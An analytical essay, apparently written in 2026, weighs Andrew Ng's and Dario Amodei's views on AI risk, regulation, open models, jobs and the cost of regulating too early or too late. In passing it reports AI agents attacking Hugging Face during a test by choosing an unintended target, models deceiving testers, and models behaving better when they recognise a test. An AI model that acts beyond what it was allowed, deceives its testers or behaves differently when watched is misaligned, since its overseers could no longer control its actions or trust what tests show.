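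Ng could fairly reply that new ideas mattered as well as scale. Today's language models depend on the Transformer, a network design that his old team at Google Brain published in 2017, and on later training with rewards. But these ideas took the field much further than Ng's 2015 comments suggested.

Amodei and Ng are predicting different things, which is partly why the events of 2026 do not settle how soon AI will match people. A model that proved theorems and directed laboratories but could not learn to drive in a few minutes might count as Amodei's "powerful AI" without being AGI in Ng's sense. So AI could become powerful in Amodei's sense in two years and still be decades away from AGI in Ng's. Amodei's definition is more useful for judging danger, because a system that cannot drive could still break into computers.

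### Whether anyone can study loss of control in advance

The comparison with Mars is partly about method. Engineers improve a machine by testing it and fixing what fails, but they cannot test one that nobody knows how to build. Researchers who try to solve its problems in advance may spend years on difficulties that never arise, and their solutions may not work on the machine that is eventually built.

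"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper on accidents, largely avoided this trap by focusing on problems that researchers could study in existing systems. Companies later trained their assistants with the method from the 2017 experiment on human preferences. This is good evidence against Ng's claim that early work could not be productive. It also supports a weaker version of his view, because the work succeeded by dealing with machines that already existed.

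Amodei came close to Ng's view in September 2026, when he wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense. He compared the early models with bacteria to make much the same point as Ng did with his comparison with Mars. But Amodei's reason was that the models were too weak to learn much from, and this stopped being true once models could deceive their testers and attack computers. He now calls the models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Ng's reason would apply for as long as AGI seems distant.

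Even so, Ng no longer talks as if it were too early to work on control. According to NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026), he said in October that there was "important engineering work to be done to corral the AI systems", and that the attack on Hugging Face had exposed "engineering problems to be solved". He compared the work to aviation, where nobody can control an aeroplane perfectly but engineers have made flying safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems. He thinks AI is in the middle of that process.

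The events of 2026 support Amodei's view that the problem can be studied now, and Ng seems largely to agree. They still disagree about whether repeated repairs will be enough. Even after a crash that kills everyone on board, engineers can improve the next plane. Repair works for AI as long as its early failures are small and people notice them. The damage at Hugging Face was minimal, which fits Ng's view so far. But some models recognise tests and behave better in them, which is a reason to doubt that failures will stay visible. Aviation is also an awkward example for Ng, who is wary of regulation, because Amodei used the same industry as his model for mandatory testing.

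Ng also objects to talk of AI escaping control because companies have an incentive to say "my rogue AI did it". When a person dents a wall with a hammer, he argues, nobody blames the hammer. He is right that a company should not escape blame this way, and Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. But OpenAI's agents chose a target the company never meant to attack, which a hammer cannot do, so blaming the company does not settle how to prevent the next attack.

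### Whether the law should govern models or their uses

Ng wants governments to regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. In *Keep Open Source Free*, he contrasts a foundation model, a general model that other products can use, with a medical device built on one. A regulator can check whether the device harms patients, but the model's developers cannot foresee every use because the model could also go into a translation service or a game. Ng praised the European Union's AI Act for assessing particular uses, such as software that sorts job applications, but objected to its "onerous" reporting duties for companies that develop foundation models.

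Ng would also make the rules stricter as a product reaches more people, to protect the public without overburdening small start-ups. In his written statement to the Senate forum, he compared a company whose chatbot has 100 million users with a research project that tests one on 100 people. The company can spread far more misinformation and can afford more lawyers.

SB 1047, the California bill that Amodei cautiously came to favour, placed duties on the developers of the largest models. Ng opposed it, and his distinction between a technology and its uses is an argument against any bill of this kind. Developers who release a model for free cannot supervise everyone who downloads it, so they may decide not to release it if they could be blamed for what those people do. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026), which does not name the bill, Ng complains of lobbying for "unreasonable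 types of liability" when other people misuse a model. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so its effect on open models was never tested.

Ng also dislikes rules that apply above a certain amount of computing power. Data Science Central's *We are seeing a bunch of AI regulatory announcements* reports his warning that "today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch". Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that chips doubled in speed every one to two years. If chip prices stayed the same, a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $3 million after five doublings, which would take five to ten years. A law with a fixed threshold would then apply to small companies.

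Amodei's November proposal avoids this by covering only companies at or near the frontier. But if a model is dangerous today, an equally capable one will probably still be dangerous in 2032, when it will be cheap to train and companies far behind the frontier could build it without being covered. Neither man has a complete answer, though regulators could test cheaper models only for the few abilities that worry them most.

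The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence on this question, and it supports Amodei's view. OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, before anyone had turned them into a product. Under a law based on applications and reach, OpenAI would have faced the fewest requirements at that stage. Ng's approach still makes sense for bias or bad medical advice, which depend on how people use a model. The two approaches can coexist. Constantin points out that a single passage of the EU's AI Act covers both loss of control and the practical risks that Ng considers more important.

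Ng has accepted some oversight of models. In early June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that set up a voluntary way for companies to share frontier models with the government. Anthropic's Mythos had shown how well AI could find weaknesses in software, and Ng called the danger from attackers "a legitimate risk". He thought the order was a close call but a reasonable compromise. His remaining dispute with Amodei is largely about whether such oversight should be voluntary.

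He explained his reluctance to go further with the example of hair braiding. A careless stylist can spread lice, so many American states demand hundreds of hours of training before anyone may braid hair for money. Ng would rather have no rule than that one. His example is convincing because the worst outcome is lice. A reader who thinks AI could help cause a pandemic will not find it convincing, so the comparison assumes the low risk that it is supposed to illustrate. Kahn makes a point in Amodei's favour in the headline of *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026), which adds that "plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation". (A DMV is an American office that issues driving licences.)

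### Whether open models spread safety or danger

Ng thinks open models make the public safer because anyone can download and run them, so no company can take them away. He expects AI that finds software flaws to help defenders in the long run, since they can repair each flaw once they know about it. The more people have such tools, the more flaws they will fix. He admits that a dangerous period comes first, when well-funded attackers may find weaknesses that poorer defenders have not yet repaired.

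Two events in 2026 support Ng. He writes in *The Batch Newsletter* that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, closed models failed to defend the company, so it used an open model, GLM 5.2. He says his own team has had a similar experience. A filter that blocks questions about hacking can also block requests from a victim who urgently needs help, which is a drawback of the safeguards Amodei relies on.

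The other event was the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), Ng writes that Anthropic barred developers from using it to build competing language models. At first, Anthropic also secretly weakened the model's answers when it detected that a user was researching language models. After complaints, it agreed to tell users when it did this but kept the restriction. The US government then required a licence for any foreign national to use Fable, and Anthropic disabled it worldwide. Customers in other countries learned that either the company or the government could cut them off almost overnight.

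Amodei urges caution because a developer cannot recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous, monitor how people use it, or stop them from removing its safeguards. He does not want to ban open models outright. In July 2026 he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He added that banning Chinese open models would do little to stop criminals, because misuse is unlikely to come from legitimate American businesses. But he wants tougher controls on the most powerful systems, open or closed.

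Which of them is right may depend on the danger. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, so widespread AI tools may well favour defence against hacking. Protecting people from a new virus is slower, because a vaccine takes months at best. Ng writes that Fable's limits on hacking and biological weapons "seem well justified on safety grounds", but a developer cannot reliably keep such limits in place once anyone can alter the model. If the limits are justified for Fable, they are also a reason not to release an equally capable model openly. So far, trials with novices have not shown that AI greatly improves their chances of making a virus in a laboratory, so Ng's optimism about the open models of 2026 may be justified.

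### Whether the warnings serve the companies

In New Delhi, Ng named three motives for talking about catastrophe: to get publicity, to persuade investors that the technology must be powerful, and to help companies win rules against cheaper competitors. He has emphasized the last most. Global Venturing reports that he told a conference for corporate investors that a handful of companies had spent billions on training models and were "scared of having to compete with open source software".

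Anthropic's treatment of Fable gives this charge some support, whatever Amodei intended. Anthropic presented its ban on building rival models as a safety measure, but Ng thought the argument "rang hollow". Anthropic could reply that AI that improves AI is one of the dangers Amodei fears most. But in June 2026 the company was using its own models to build better ones while restricting other people from doing the same.

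The export restrictions are harder to fit into Ng's theory that the warnings are marketing, because they hurt Anthropic's business by forcing it to withdraw a new product. Ng argues that the fear-based marketing backfired, because a company that tells the government it has built a bomb should expect export controls. He may be right, but a company that sincerely believed its warnings would face the same controls. Axios reports that Amodei has acknowledged that a ban on open models would protect companies like his from competition, but said this "has never been my goal".

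Ng describes the warnings of September 2026 as a new wave of publicity, but Constantin found that tech workers were imitating one another and saw no sign of coordination. Ng has interests of his own, since he runs several AI ventures, and companies that build products on other people's models benefit when those models are free. None of this shows who is right about the danger. Ng partly accepts that in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), where he writes that he deeply disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction but respects their intellectual honesty.

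### How they moved apart on jobs

In 2015 Ng sounded much as Amodei does now about jobs. He expected machines to displace workers in all kinds of fields much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015) reports his view that the worst case was widespread unemployment, not killer robots.

Ng now rejects the idea of a jobs apocalypse. The AI Wire reports his estimate that AI can do about 30 to 40% of many jobs, which he says makes the rest of the work more valuable. Each worker would be 1.4 to 1.7 times as productive if AI did that share instantly, according to the formula Amodei uses for farming. Amodei accepts this reasoning as long as people have enough left to do, but he expects AI's share to keep rising. Ng says that openings for engineers have increased, and Amodei agreed in January 2026 that AI was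 probably not displacing jobs yet. The evidence so far is therefore closer to Ng's present view, though Amodei's five-year forecast has several years to run.

### Which mistake costs more

Ng thinks false alarms kill people, and his main example is nuclear power. He writes that oil companies spent years spreading fear of it, and that the resulting lack of nuclear plants led to millions of premature deaths from air pollution. Few people notice such deaths, because nobody can identify who would have been saved. Amodei, with his father's death in mind, also counts delay as a harm.

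Amodei gives more weight to the risk of regulating too late. A legislature can repeal a law that turns out to be too strict, but nobody can undo a pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI. Ng could answer that bad rules last a long time in practice, as they did for nuclear power. That is a good reason to give a law an expiry date, but a weaker reason to wait for a disaster before passing one.

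Some critics think Amodei himself has waited too long. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that nearly three years passed between the release of ChatGPT and California's disclosure law, SB 53. If powerful AI is one or two years away, as Amodei says, gathering evidence before regulating could easily take too long. His proposals since June 2026 partly answer this criticism, but Congress has not passed any of them.

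The choice depends mostly on how large the risk is. If a year's delay cost some number of lives in lost cures, it would save more lives than it cost only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than this:

break-even reduction in risk = lives lost through the delay ÷ number of people alive

Suppose the delay caused six million deaths, about a tenth of the number in a normal year. With eight billion people alive, it would have to reduce the risk by 0.075 percentage points, or about one in 1,300, to prevent as many deaths as it caused. Ng put the whole risk at one in 10 million, which is equivalent to 800 expected deaths. On his figure, a delay that caused six million deaths could not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk completely. For someone who thought the risk was 2%, the extra year would break even by removing less than a twentieth of it.

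The events of 2026 have not shown which mistake is worse. AI has not caused a catastrophe, and the United States has not passed a strict federal law whose effects anyone could measure. But Ng's estimate requires extraordinary confidence. If he allowed a 1% chance that people like Amodei are broadly right about AI, and a 1% chance of extinction if they are, the total risk would be at least one in 10,000, a thousand times his estimate.
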